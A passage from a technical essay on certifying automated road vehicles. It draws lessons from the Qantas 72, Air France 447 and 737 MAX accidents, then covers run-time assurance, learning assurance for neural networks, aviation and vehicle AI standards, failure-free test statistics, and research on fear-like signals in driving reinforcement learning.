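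For one reading after the pause, the computers did not compare the average with the third sensor or limit how quickly the average could change. They also never rejected unit 1, because no single spike lasted a full second. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation using these values. The captain pulled back immediately, but the inputs had no effect for about 1.8 seconds.

The two channels in each computer didn't detect the error either. Different teams had written the software for each channel, but they worked from the same specification, so both channels contained the same flaw. MC/DC would probably not have detected it, because the flaw involved the timing of two spikes, not the logic of a single decision.

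The event injured 119 people, and the ATSB rated it hazardous rather than catastrophic. It was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the ATSB concluded that the design met the certification limit of 10⁻⁷. This estimate rests on a single event, so the true rate could plausibly be several times higher.

Airbus sent airlines a new procedure eight days after the accident, and regulators soon made it mandatory. When another Qantas A330 had the same fault that December, the crew switched off the faulty unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus then removed the 1.2-second memory from the software, added a check for readings that jump back and forth, and included such patterns in its guidance for designers.

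The maker of the motorway car could make a similar mistake. If its software raises an alarm after three consecutive missing images, a loose connector that loses two images, delivers one and loses two more will not trigger it. The maker should test intermittent faults, especially when the software switches modes.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, passed through high cloud, where ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. The three probes were identical and flew through the same ice, so they could all fail together, and voting could not handle this shared cause of failure.

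The computers worked as designed. They detected the inconsistent speeds, disconnected the autopilot and changed to alternate law. The aircraft was flying steadily, and the airspeed displays were wrong for about a minute at most. If the pilots had held roughly the same pitch and engine power, they could probably have waited for the probes to clear.

Instead, the startled pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the ocean four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

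The BEA's final report of July 2012 described how the design made the situation harder to understand. Several systems had detected the speed problem, but the pilots' display listed only its consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the software treated angle-of-attack readings below that speed as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. A confused pilot could easily conclude that lowering the nose had caused the stall.

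Before the accident, the safety assessment had rated a total loss of airspeed information only as "major" because it assumed that pilots would control the aircraft, recognise the problem and follow the procedure, none of which this crew did. The BEA found that neither copilot had trained to fly manually or handle unreliable airspeed at high altitude, and it described a poorly managed "startle effect".

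The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) restricted the type of probe that had iced up and proposed new certification standards covering ice crystals. Air France added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed, stalls and alternate law. The BEA also recommended training pilots to cope with surprise, adding a dedicated warning when the computers detect such a fault, and reviewing how the stall warning works at very low speeds. EASA kept the "major" rating after its test pilots retested the failure in a simulator, but this is weak support for the rating because test pilots who expect the failure are not startled by it.

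The courts took 17 years to reach a conviction. In 2023 a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France, finding some errors but no certain causal link to the crash. An appeals court reversed the acquittal on 21 May 2026 and convicted both of involuntary manslaughter, with the maximum fine of €225,000, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reported that the case is likely to continue. The case is a warning to carmakers that blaming the person who took over may not be a complete defence, even when the aircraft's systems worked as designed.

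### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose at high angles of attack by moving the horizontal tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, which crashed into the sea near Jakarta and killed all 189 people on board. Another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar sequence of events, killing 157. Within a week, airlines worldwide had stopped flying the 737 MAX, according to Code7700's *case study lion air 610*.

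The rules forbid designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, yet a single failed sensor had done so. The design passed because Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major" rather than "catastrophic". KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from the official Indonesian investigation, criticised the assumptions behind that rating. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing also had not considered what would happen if a false reading activated MCAS repeatedly.

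A "catastrophic" rating would have required a second source of data and probably much closer scrutiny of the software. Better coding or more test coverage would not have helped, because MCAS did what its specification required.

The investigators listed nine contributing factors rather than blaming the design alone, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). A former head of the FAA's accident investigation division told the *Los Angeles Times* that the report confirmed both an unsafe design and inadequate FAA oversight (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019).

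Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and switch itself off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It now activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training before pilots could fly the aircraft again.

Following a law on aircraft certification that Congress passed in 2020, the FAA issued guidance in 2024 telling makers to clearly document certain technical details, failure modes and pilot response times. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule issued the same month, standardised the criteria for assessing systems, including flight controls. Some of this work began long before the crashes, since an advisory group had raised concerns in 1998 about complex, highly integrated systems.

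Carmakers are also tempted to assume that people will respond quickly. If the maker of the motorway car assumes that a fallback user will brake within three seconds, it can rate a failure as easier to control and fit fewer backups. An assessor should ask how the rating would change if the user took 15 seconds.

### Run-time assurance

Some functions are too complex to verify at the level their hazards demand. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from the standards body ASTM International, describes a way to use them anyway, called run-time assurance. Its basic architecture has four parts:

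- The complex function, which might contain a neural network, controls the aircraft in normal conditions.
- A monitor checks whether the aircraft is still within safe limits.
- A simpler recovery function can keep the aircraft safe or bring it back within those limits.
- A switch transfers control from the complex function to the recovery function when the monitor detects a problem.

Engineers develop the monitor, switch and recovery function to the level the hazard requires. They can develop the complex function to a lower level because the other parts limit the harm it can do. The US Air Force uses a similar arrangement in its F-16 fighters, where a separate system rolls the wings level and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react.

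The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. Suppose a learned planner is driving the motorway car at 100 km/h towards a stationary lorry, and the recovery function brakes at 4 m/s². As in the earlier stopping example, the car needs 96 metres to stop, plus 14 metres if the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond. The monitor must intervene when the lorry is at least 110 metres away. Intervening much earlier would be safer in this case but would cause more unnecessary braking.

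The monitor also needs its own source of data, such as radar, because low sun could hide the lorry from a monitor that shared the planner's camera software. Even then, simple rules can cover distance and speed but not every kind of bad driving. For example, a monitor that checks stopping distance would not prevent the car from driving round a police roadblock.

The monitor and recovery function can also cause accidents. MCAS and the A330's stall protection were both meant to make flight safer, but both lowered the nose because of false data. For the motorway car, engineers must analyse the effects of the monitor braking for no reason as carefully as those of it failing to brake. They must also decide when the complex function may take control again, since a car that switches back and forth every second could be worse than either function alone.

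### What carries over to cars

Aircraft usually have more time than cars to respond. Qantas 72 lost 690 feet in its first dive and still had more than 36,000 feet below it, and the crew of Air France 447 had over four minutes. In the earlier example of a van braking ahead, the motorway car had about two seconds to start braking. A flight crew can sometimes work through a checklist, but the car must have an automatic response ready.

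Unlike an airliner, a car can stop. The Qantas crew needed 50 minutes to reach a runway after the first dive, and the flight controls had to work the whole time. The motorway car in the earlier example needs about seven seconds to stop in its lane, or three minutes to reach the exit. A car's backups can therefore be simpler and less durable than an airliner's, provided they take over almost instantly.

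Airline pilots train in simulators and work in pairs, yet surprise overwhelmed the crew of Air France 447, one of whom had more than 6,500 flying hours. The fallback user of an automated vehicle may never have practised a takeover, so aviation's experience is a strong argument against relying on that person for anything urgent.

The expected number of failures also depends on fleet size. Over 15 years, the earlier example's fleet of a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would accumulate 6 billion hours. At aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, a single failure condition would occur about six times. The car would therefore not meet the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody expects the failure during the life of the whole fleet. However, each car accident would probably kill fewer people than an aircraft accident, so it would not be fair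 to apply the aviation limit to cars unchanged.

Rare faults appear sooner in a large fleet. The flaw behind the Qantas accident did not appear until 2008, after the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, had flown 28 million hours. A million cars would drive that many hours in less than four weeks. This only helps if the maker detects the first event, understands it and updates the other cars before it happens again.

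Redundancy is harder to afford in a car than in an airliner. An extra $2,000 of sensors adds 5% to the price of a $40,000 car, while an extra $200,000 adds 0.1% to the price of a $200 million airliner. An airliner's triple sensors and five flight computers would be excessive for a vehicle that can stop within seconds. But the maker of the motorway car could reasonably apply the ban on catastrophic single failures to everything that has to work until the car has stopped.

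## Gathering evidence for a learned component

The motorway car's forward perception, which is mostly a learned component, has to keep working until the car has stopped. DO-178C requires engineers to trace requirements into aircraft software, but they can't do this with a trained neural network. Regulators and standards bodies are therefore developing a different kind of evidence, based on the data, the training and the results.

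### Why training breaks the link to requirements

In the anti-stall example, the software rejects a sensor after more than 25 disagreements, and a reviewer can find the line of code containing the number 25. A network that detects lorries has no such line. Engineers give it many labelled images, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The finished network may contain 50 million of these numbers, each affecting many detections, and nobody can pick out the ones that mean "lorry".

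*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation by the committee drafting a machine-learning standard for aviation, lists three assumptions behind existing standards: engineers work from explicit knowledge, such as requirements and models; people design software that other people can understand and audit; and source code is traceable to functional requirements. None of these assumptions holds for the inside of a trained network.

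Measuring test coverage doesn't help much either. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds stored numbers, so a single image can execute almost every statement in it. That nearly meets the code coverage DO-178C requires at level C, but it provides hardly any evidence that the network detects lorries.

A network can also contain the equivalent of code that no requirement calls for, without anyone noticing. For example, it might have learned to recognise lorries partly by the dark shadow underneath them, which would work in sunshine but fail under cloud.

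EASA proposed an alternative called "learning assurance". Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021) reported that EASA wanted to shift the assurance process towards the correctness and completeness of the data and the learning itself. EASA saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on a sample of data performs adequately on data it has never processed.

### Defining the task and the input domain

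The maker starts by specifying what the component must do. In the earlier run-time assurance example, the car had to start reacting at least 110 metres from a stationary lorry, so the maker might require the camera network to report any vehicle in the lane from at least 130 metres away.

The maker also has to define a failure. Suppose the network misses a lorry in 1% of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing it in ten images in a row would be one in 10²⁰. But in low sun the network may miss the lorry in every image until the car is too close. The maker should therefore count failures per approach rather than per image, and count an approach as a failure if the network has not reported the lorry by the time the car is 130 metres away.

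The input domain describes the conditions in which the component has to meet these requirements, in more detail than the car's ODD. For example, an ODD of "motorways, in dry weather or rain" might become ranges for the height of the sun, rainfall, the curve of the road, dirt on the lens and the angle of the camera. EASA, however, uses "ODD" for the more detailed domain of the AI component and calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain".

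EASA treats these declared domains as a "proxy" for traceability, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper. The developer can't link an output to a rule, but can show that the input was within the conditions the system was designed to handle. This is a weaker link than a trace to code, because the network can still miss the lorry in low sun on a dry motorway, even though those conditions are inside the motorway car's domain.

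### Setting requirements for the data

EASA (2026) expects developers to control how they collect, select and label data, and to show that the data are representative. Data also need to be complete, meaning they cover the whole input domain. These aims can conflict. If low sun makes up 0.5% of motorway driving, a representative set of 10,000 images contains only 50 with low sun, which is too few to test that condition properly.

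An average score can hide poor performance in a rare condition. Suppose a network makes errors in 0.1% of ordinary images and 20% of low-sun images. If low-sun images make up about 0.5% of the total, the overall error rate is only about 0.2%. The maker should collect extra low-sun data, set a separate target for that condition and report its results separately.

Covering every combination of conditions takes a very large number of tests. Four ranges of sun height, four of rainfall, five road layouts, eight types of vehicle and five distances give 3,200 combinations. Testing each in fifty separate encounters would require 160,000 encounters, some of them very rare. Engineers can instead cover every pair of values, which takes far fewer tests, but they might then never test a combination of three, such as a white lorry on a wet road in low sun.

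Engineers also have to keep the test data separate from the training data. If they randomly split the images from one drive between the two sets, almost identical images will end up in both, and the network will score well on scenes it has effectively already learned. They should instead assign whole drives, and preferably whole routes, to one set or the other.

Labels need independent checking. A person labelling a washed-out image may miss the same lorry that the network misses, and the test will then count the network's error as correct. For low-sun images, the maker could check the labels against lidar recordings.

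Many developers now use software to label data. According to EASA, a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the developer should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A manufacturer that labels ten million images automatically and checks only a sample relies on the tool for the rest.

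### Training and verification

During training, engineers have to balance two kinds of error, which EASA listed among the main challenges in its 2024 concept paper. A model that is too simple misses real patterns (bias), while one that is too flexible fits accidental details of its training data (variance). Engineers usually compare candidate models on a validation set and reserve the final test set for the one they choose. If they try 50 versions on the test set and keep the best, its score will be too optimistic because it will be partly luck.

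They should also record the exact data, software, settings and random starting values. Otherwise, nobody can rebuild the model or find out whether a change in its behaviour came from new data or a new setting.

Verification has to cover generalisation and robustness. Engineers test generalisation by measuring performance on new drives from across the input domain. They test robustness by altering images slightly and checking that the outputs remain acceptable. They might dim or blur an image, add dirt, or simulate a camera tilted by half a degree. At 100 metres, that tilt shifts an object's apparent position by 87 centimetres, enough to place a lorry near the edge of the wrong lane.

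Engineers can't test every change to a network's input, so a network that passes its tests may still react badly to a change nobody thought of. EASA's research project on approving machine learning, MLEAP, studied practical methods for assessing generalisation, data completeness and robustness. Regulators' need for this project suggests that these methods are less settled than ordinary software testing.

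Explanations can reveal faults that are missing from the scores. For example, a map of the pixels that most influenced a detection might show that the network relied mainly on the shadow under a lorry. Engineers could then test it on cloudy days. EASA distinguishes this kind of explanation, for developers and investigators, from the simpler information a user needs during operation.

### Integrating, freezing and monitoring the model

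A network that passes its tests on a powerful development computer can behave differently in the car. To make it run fast enough, engineers often store its numbers with less precision, which can change some outputs. They therefore have to repeat important tests on the car's computer, with its real cameras and timing. According to mefby, EASA draws the process as a W, in which the first V covers the data and the model and the second covers their implementation.

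The draft aviation standard treats the model and the data processing it needs to run as a single unit for assurance, called a "machine learning constituent". This boundary is sensible because changing the software that crops or brightens images can alter detections even if the network stays the same.

Developers then freeze the model. Under the draft standard, a deployed model is like ordinary software in that its behaviour no longer changes through learning. If motorway cars each kept learning from their own journeys, they would gradually diverge from one another and from the design the authority approved. A maker can still retrain the model centrally, but approving retrained models is part of maintaining the safety case.

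A frozen model can become less accurate as the world changes. For example, new lorries may have unfamiliar shapes, or camera lenses may cloud with age. EASA therefore asks how an organisation will detect declining performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Out-of-distribution detectors can flag some unfamiliar inputs, but the maker also needs to check a sample of ordinary drives, because a network can be wrong with high confidence about familiar-looking inputs.

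### How the standards and proposals compare

Four documents deal with this process, and only one of them is a published standard.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024, voluntary | AI in road vehicles |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications, published in November 2025 | AI that assists people or works with them, using supervised or unsupervised learning |
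| EASA's concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, published in June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | As of August 2025, supervised models that do not learn in service, up to DAL C |

In supervised learning, each training example has a correct answer, such as "lorry". Unsupervised learning looks for patterns without such answers. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Symbolic AI reasons from explicit facts and rules.

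ISO/PAS 8800 is the natural starting point for the motorway car because it was written for road vehicles and is available now. The UN's working group on AI in vehicles also uses it in its catalogue of risks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the catalogue listed 23 risks in April 2026, across five stages from specification to monitoring in use, and matched each with ISO/PAS 8800 or other documents that address it. The risks include insufficient test coverage and distribution shift, where real inputs come to differ from the training data. A maker can use the catalogue to check for gaps, but it does not set a passing score.

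NPA 2025-07 is closer to law. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, as a general framework for trustworthy AI in aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. NPA 2025-07 covers EASA's Levels 1 and 2, in which AI assists a person or acts under human oversight. These levels are unrelated to SAE's levels for cars. A driverless car is closer to EASA's Level 3, "advanced automation", which NPA 2025-07 leaves out.

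The June 2026 concept paper covers Level 3, including operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed on 12 August. The paper is more ambitious than the proposed rules but carries less legal weight.

Its most debatable idea is "net safety benefit". As mefby describes it, an applicant whose AI demonstrably makes operations safer overall could develop that AI to an assurance level one step lower. The reduction would not apply to catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would decide each case. Without the reduction, strict requirements might keep a life-saving system out of service. But the applicant has to prove the benefit before the system has much service history, and the lower level means less evidence that it works. EASA's suggestion of "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data to build up experience, would help provide that evidence. A car maker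 could similarly run a new perception network without connecting it to the brakes.

ED-324 is the most restrictive of the four. As presented in August 2025, it could not be used for a component that required a level above DAL C, the level at which the worst effect of an error is "major". If the motorway car's network missed a lorry at 100 km/h, people could die, so the network could not qualify by itself. However, aviation's rules for independent functions sometimes allow a developer to pair a level C component with a level A one. A learned detector might therefore be acceptable alongside a conventional radar system that could by itself prevent the collision. UN Regulation 185 does not impose this limit on car makers, but the limit is a useful test of whether their design depends too heavily on one network.

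The committee's presentation also described safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is true only if the thresholds apply to each dangerous condition separately. The network with a 0.2% average error rate could pass a 1% threshold while missing lorries in a fifth of low-sun images.

ED-324 has not yet been published. In August 2025 the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first SAE ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, and the target date has slipped six months to 31 December 2026. The working group next meets on 7 December, so publication this year is still possible. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027. Until then, developers using reinforcement learning have EASA's draft guidance but no equivalent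 from this committee.

### What failure-free testing can prove

Suppose a component has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of completing n trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the 95% upper bound on p, set this equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

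p ≈ 3/n

This rule is why, as noted earlier, it takes about 3,000 takeovers, none of them late, to show that fewer than one in 1,000 is late. The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show that.

The same rule applies to hours of driving if failures occur independently at a constant rate. The table assumes 100 test cars running day and night, which together drive 876,000 hours a year.

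| Maximum failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 test cars |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 4 months |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 34 years |
| One in 100 million hours | 300 million | 342 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | about 3,400 years |

After a single failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours driven, so the cars would need about 4.7 billion hours to support a claim of one failure per billion hours.

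A million customers' cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would accumulate 3 billion hours in seven and a half years. But the maker would have to sell the cars before the test was complete, and customers would bear the risk it was meant to measure. Waymo's fleet has driven far fewer hours. At an average of 20 mph, its 270 million driverless miles would have taken 13.5 million hours. If a type of failure never occurred in that time, the rule gives an upper bound on its rate of one in 4.5 million hours.

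Makers can support stronger claims by dividing the problem into parts and gathering evidence for each. Suppose the motorway car meets a lorry hidden by low sun once every 1,000 hours. The maker arranges 3,000 independent encounters, and the network detects the lorry every time. The upper bound is then one miss per 1,000 encounters, or one per million hours of driving. If a radar monitor catches all but one in 1,000 of those misses, the bound for the combined system is one undetected lorry per billion hours.

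That final number was calculated by multiplying the others, not observed, and it is correct only if the radar and the camera fail independently. If the radar's antenna is wet on 5% of the evenings when the camera misses a lorry, and the radar then misses it too, the figure worsens to roughly one in 20 million hours. Most of the work in the safety argument is therefore justifying the multiplication.

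### Which assumptions break on the road

Road tests seldom consist of independent trials. A camera recording 30 images a second produces 108,000 images in an hour, but they may show only one sunset and one stretch of motorway. If the network handles one image of that sunset correctly, it will probably handle almost all of them correctly. The maker should therefore count separate encounters rather than images, and even these may not be independent if the test cars repeat the same route every evening.

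The test conditions must also match those in which customers drive. Testing without failures through a Spanish summer is little evidence of how the component will perform in a Finnish autumn, when the sun is low for much of the day and the road is often wet. Test drivers may also keep the lenses cleaner than owners do. If 5% of customers' driving involves conditions that never occurred in the test, the 3/n rule gives no bound on the failure rate in those conditions.

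The calculation also assumes that the component does not change. If the maker installs a new version of the network every two months, 100 test cars can accumulate only about 146,000 hours on each version. If no failures occur, those hours support an upper bound of one failure per 49,000 hours. Results from an earlier version are still useful, but the maker has to show why they apply to the new one, because a retrained network may improve on average but get worse at detecting one type of lorry.

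Finally, the maker has to detect the failures. A network that misses a parked lorry in the next lane may not cause any braking, swerving or complaint. If the maker's checks find only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles to about 6/n. Comparing the camera's output with lidar recordings will find more failures than waiting for the test driver to intervene.

### The case for end-to-end models

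Gathering this evidence is easier when the learned component has a narrow job, such as detecting vehicles, than when an end-to-end model does the whole driving task from raw sensor data. Applied Intuition, a developer of driving software, describes the end-to-end approach.

Developers have a reasonable technical argument for end-to-end models. In a conventional design, perception software passes a list of objects to a planner, and the planner can't use anything missing from that list. If the list contains only each vehicle's position and speed, it won't show that a lorry's load is coming loose. An end-to-end model can learn to use such details without an engineer anticipating them.

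A learned driving system can also cost less to introduce in a new place. Japan's government has acknowledged that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, according to GlobalAutoRegs. MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, announces adoption of Embodied AI for Japan's complex driving environments* reports the British developer's claim that its system adapted to Japan within months, faster than map-based systems could. The OECD's *Uber and Hinomaru Kotsu Partner for Tokyo Robotaxi Pilot Using AI Technology* (2026) describes plans to use Wayve's system in Nissan Leaf taxis in Tokyo in late 2026. Fast adaptation is good evidence of lower costs, but the developer still has to show that the system drives safely in each new place.

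McKinsey's *Reinventing autonomous driving in the age of generative AI* reports a November 2025 survey of more than 40 industry leaders on the main challenges in driver assistance. Safety assurance was the most common answer, at 23%. The survey was small and informal, and it was not limited to end-to-end systems.

Testing an end-to-end model is harder partly because driving rarely has one correct answer. An image either contains a lorry or does not, but a driver can safely pass a slow lorry in many ways. Errors can also build up. A model that steers slightly too far left gets a slightly unusual view of the road, which may lead to a larger error. Engineers can't detect this by comparing the model's steering with recorded human driving, because the recorded car never drifted. They need a simulator or a test track, where the model's actions change what it encounters next.

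Some developers combine the approaches. Tier IV, a Japanese company, uses a learned model to predict traffic and plan paths, and adds rule-based parts to make the system stable and easier to interpret, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Autoware's *Detailed Architectural Interface* describes an open-source design in which several planners propose paths and a selector ranks them. The design also allows for checks on the paths, such as whether they obey traffic signals. This gives assessors something conventional to examine. But ranking the paths won't help if they all run into a lorry that none of the planners detected.

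### The UN debate of October 2026

At the UN meeting in Sydney on 6–9 October, Japan raised concerns about the opacity and reproducibility of end-to-end models and about the analysis of crashes. Its paper proposes that delegates identify the issues, then discuss them, including whether end-to-end systems need specific requirements, before considering changes to the regulations.

An engineer investigating a dangerous manoeuvre needs to reproduce it. This can be difficult because some models use random numbers to generate possible paths, and small differences in calculation can also change the result. The manufacturer can reduce this problem by recording the random values and all the sensor data, although that requires a lot of storage.

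Crash analysis is a serious concern for a model that turns images directly into steering and braking commands. Investigators of the Cruise crash could identify the misclassified impact and the untracked legs because that system produced intermediate results. With a direct model, they might have had only the images and the commands. They could still have edited the recorded images and rerun the model to see what changed its behaviour, but this would have explained the crash less directly.

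The Netherlands proposed a different approach at the UN AI group's meeting in Tokyo on 26–27 October. Its AI management system would regulate the company's processes instead of adding technical requirements for the model. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would complement the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates, without requiring product-specific AI tests or new approval for each model update.

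An AI audit might work somewhat like the audits under UN Regulation 156. A manufacturer documents its system for managing software updates, and the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, or a technical service it designates audits that system. If the system complies, RDW issues a certificate, according to its *Software updates*. An AI audit could check whether the company keeps test data separate, records changes and acts on failures found in service.

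The strongest argument for the Dutch approach is that AI methods change faster than regulations. An audit of how a company chooses its test data would remain useful after a new type of model replaced the current one. It would also address organisational risks that a vehicle test can't reveal. In April the United Kingdom had proposed adding several of these risks to the UN catalogue, including a lack of independence between the people who develop a model and those who verify it.

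But a company can follow a good process and still produce a model that misses lorries in low sun. One of the standards behind the proposal, ISO/IEC 42001, applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, as SIST's *Information technology* (2026) explains. A standard this general can't specify how far ahead a car must detect a lorry. A further audit would also add paperwork. In September, three industry associations objected that another UN proposal could lead to existing management systems being approved two or three times.

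The two proposals are compatible, because Japan is concerned with what investigators and assessors can learn from the vehicle, while the Dutch system would govern the company that makes it. It is less clear whether the UN can write rules for end-to-end models at all. The group now responsible for Regulation 185 has instructions to keep its proposals technology-neutral, and a rule that applied only to end-to-end models would arguably violate those instructions. Delegates could avoid this by requiring every maker, whatever its technology, to be able to replay a crash and identify what caused the vehicle's behaviour. A conventional system would probably meet that requirement easily, while an end-to-end system would need extra work.

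Neither proposal will produce binding rules soon. The AI group received a one-year extension and is due to submit a formal document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In its draft, the group says only that current rules may need to be evaluated for how well they suit the testing and updating of AI. In the meantime, a maker that chooses an end-to-end model for the motorway car should build in the recording and replay tools from the start, because it can't recover crash data that the car never stored.

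## Fitting a fear-like signal into certification

Suppose the maker of the motorway car adds a learned signal, a number between 0 and 1, that rises when the road looks dangerous or unfamiliar. Light spray might raise it to 0.2, and heavy spray with a swerving lorry ahead to 0.8. As the number rises, the car slows, leaves a larger gap and avoids overtaking. This signal is an affect-like component, which means a learned internal signal modelled on an emotion, in this case fear. It sums up danger or uncertainty and changes several aspects of how the car drives.

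No vehicle or aviation standard appears to name affect-like components or set requirements for them. An assessor would have to apply the general rules for hazards, monitors and learned components, so the integrity levels suggested below are inferences from those rules. The levels depend mostly on what the signal can do, so a signal that only affects the car's training needs different evidence from one that can apply the brakes.

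### Experiments with artificial fear

Most of this research uses reinforcement learning. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) addresses a weakness of the method. As a model improves, it has fewer accidents, so accidents drop out of the recent experience it trains on. It can then lose the behaviour that prevented them. In one test, a player earned more points higher up a hill but fell off the top if it went too far. A standard model learned to stay back from the edge but later started walking over it again.

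The team added a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of moves. It trains on a lasting store of the moments before past catastrophes, along with a store of safe moments. The training program then subtracts the prediction from the value of each action:

value to learn = reward + best expected future reward − λ × fear

If fear is 0.8 and the weight λ is 0.5, the action loses 0.4 points. On the hill, every model trained this way stopped falling within 14 runs.

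The results were less consistent in Atari video games, where the team counted each lost life as a catastrophe. The model scored higher in both Asteroids and Seaquest. It died less often in Asteroids but about as often as before in Seaquest, perhaps because the extra points outweighed the penalty. A vehicle maker that adds a fear penalty to a reward for fast journeys could similarly get faster journeys without fewer crashes.

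Timing also mattered when a model had to balance a pole on a cart. In the unsuccessful runs, fear rose only five moves before the pole fell, too late to save it, so the team widened the window to 20 moves. If the motorway car makes ten decisions a second, it travels 14 metres in five moves. In the earlier run-time assurance example, it needed 110 metres to react to a stationary lorry and stop, a distance it would cover in about 40 moves at that speed.

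McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, took fear from people. Four licensed drivers each steered a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes while a sensor recorded the pulse in one finger. The pulse wave shrinks when a person is startled or anxious, because the body diverts blood to the muscles and vital organs. A network learned to predict the size of the wave from the driver's view, and its output became part of the reward for a self-driving model:

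total reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted calm

The model with λ at about 0.25 learned faster and went longer without a collision than one trained on the task alone. When λ was zero, the model stayed safe by barely moving. The pulse-based reward also beat a simpler one based on distance to the nearest wall, which suggests that the drivers' reactions contained other useful information, such as the danger of turning at speed.

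Four people in a maze are a small sample, and a driver's pulse is an imperfect label for danger. If low sun hides a lorry from both the driver and the camera, the driver stays calm and the network learns to treat the scene as safe. A driver who is used to tailgating may also stay calm while doing it.

On the code page for *FNI-RL*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe a method modelled on the amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to threats. The model generates traffic scenarios in which an adversary tries to make things worse, and learns to drive while keeping its predicted fear within a limit. The team trained it on simulated junctions and a longer route. According to NTU (2024), the Singapore university where the team developed it, the model had fewer collisions and traffic violations than other driving programs and was better than human drivers at avoiding a vehicle that suddenly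 cut in.

Two papers from 2026 use a fear signal to decide who or what should drive. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) predicts the next few moments of traffic and computes the signal from the predicted collision risk and uncertainty. The normal driving policy stays in control while the signal is mild, and an emergency policy takes over when it is strong. At the paper's hardest simulated junction, the car crossed without a collision 97.1% of the time, compared with 93.5% for FNI-RL.

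Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, hand control to an "expert" when fear passes a threshold, then train the car on what the expert did. Their fear signal is a weighted sum:

fear = β × predicted safety cost + (1 − β) × model uncertainty

A second signal, called curiosity, measures how far the last prediction was from what actually happened. High curiosity lowers the threshold, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar traffic. They tested the method on 100 scenarios adapted from Waymo's driving recordings, once with ordinary traffic and once with traffic they had made deliberately dangerous:

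| Method | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Collisions, dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (SAC) | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 8.8% | 13.2% |

These are large improvements, but one collision in every 11 ordinary scenarios is far too many for a road vehicle. Both 2026 teams also ran the older method themselves, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than a rival's.

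Besides running simulations, Hu and colleagues tested a small wheeled robot, which reached its goal in all 80 trials across four indoor courses. By the 3/n rule, 80 successes support a failure rate below about 4%, but only for those courses at speeds under half a metre per second.

### What the word "fear" adds

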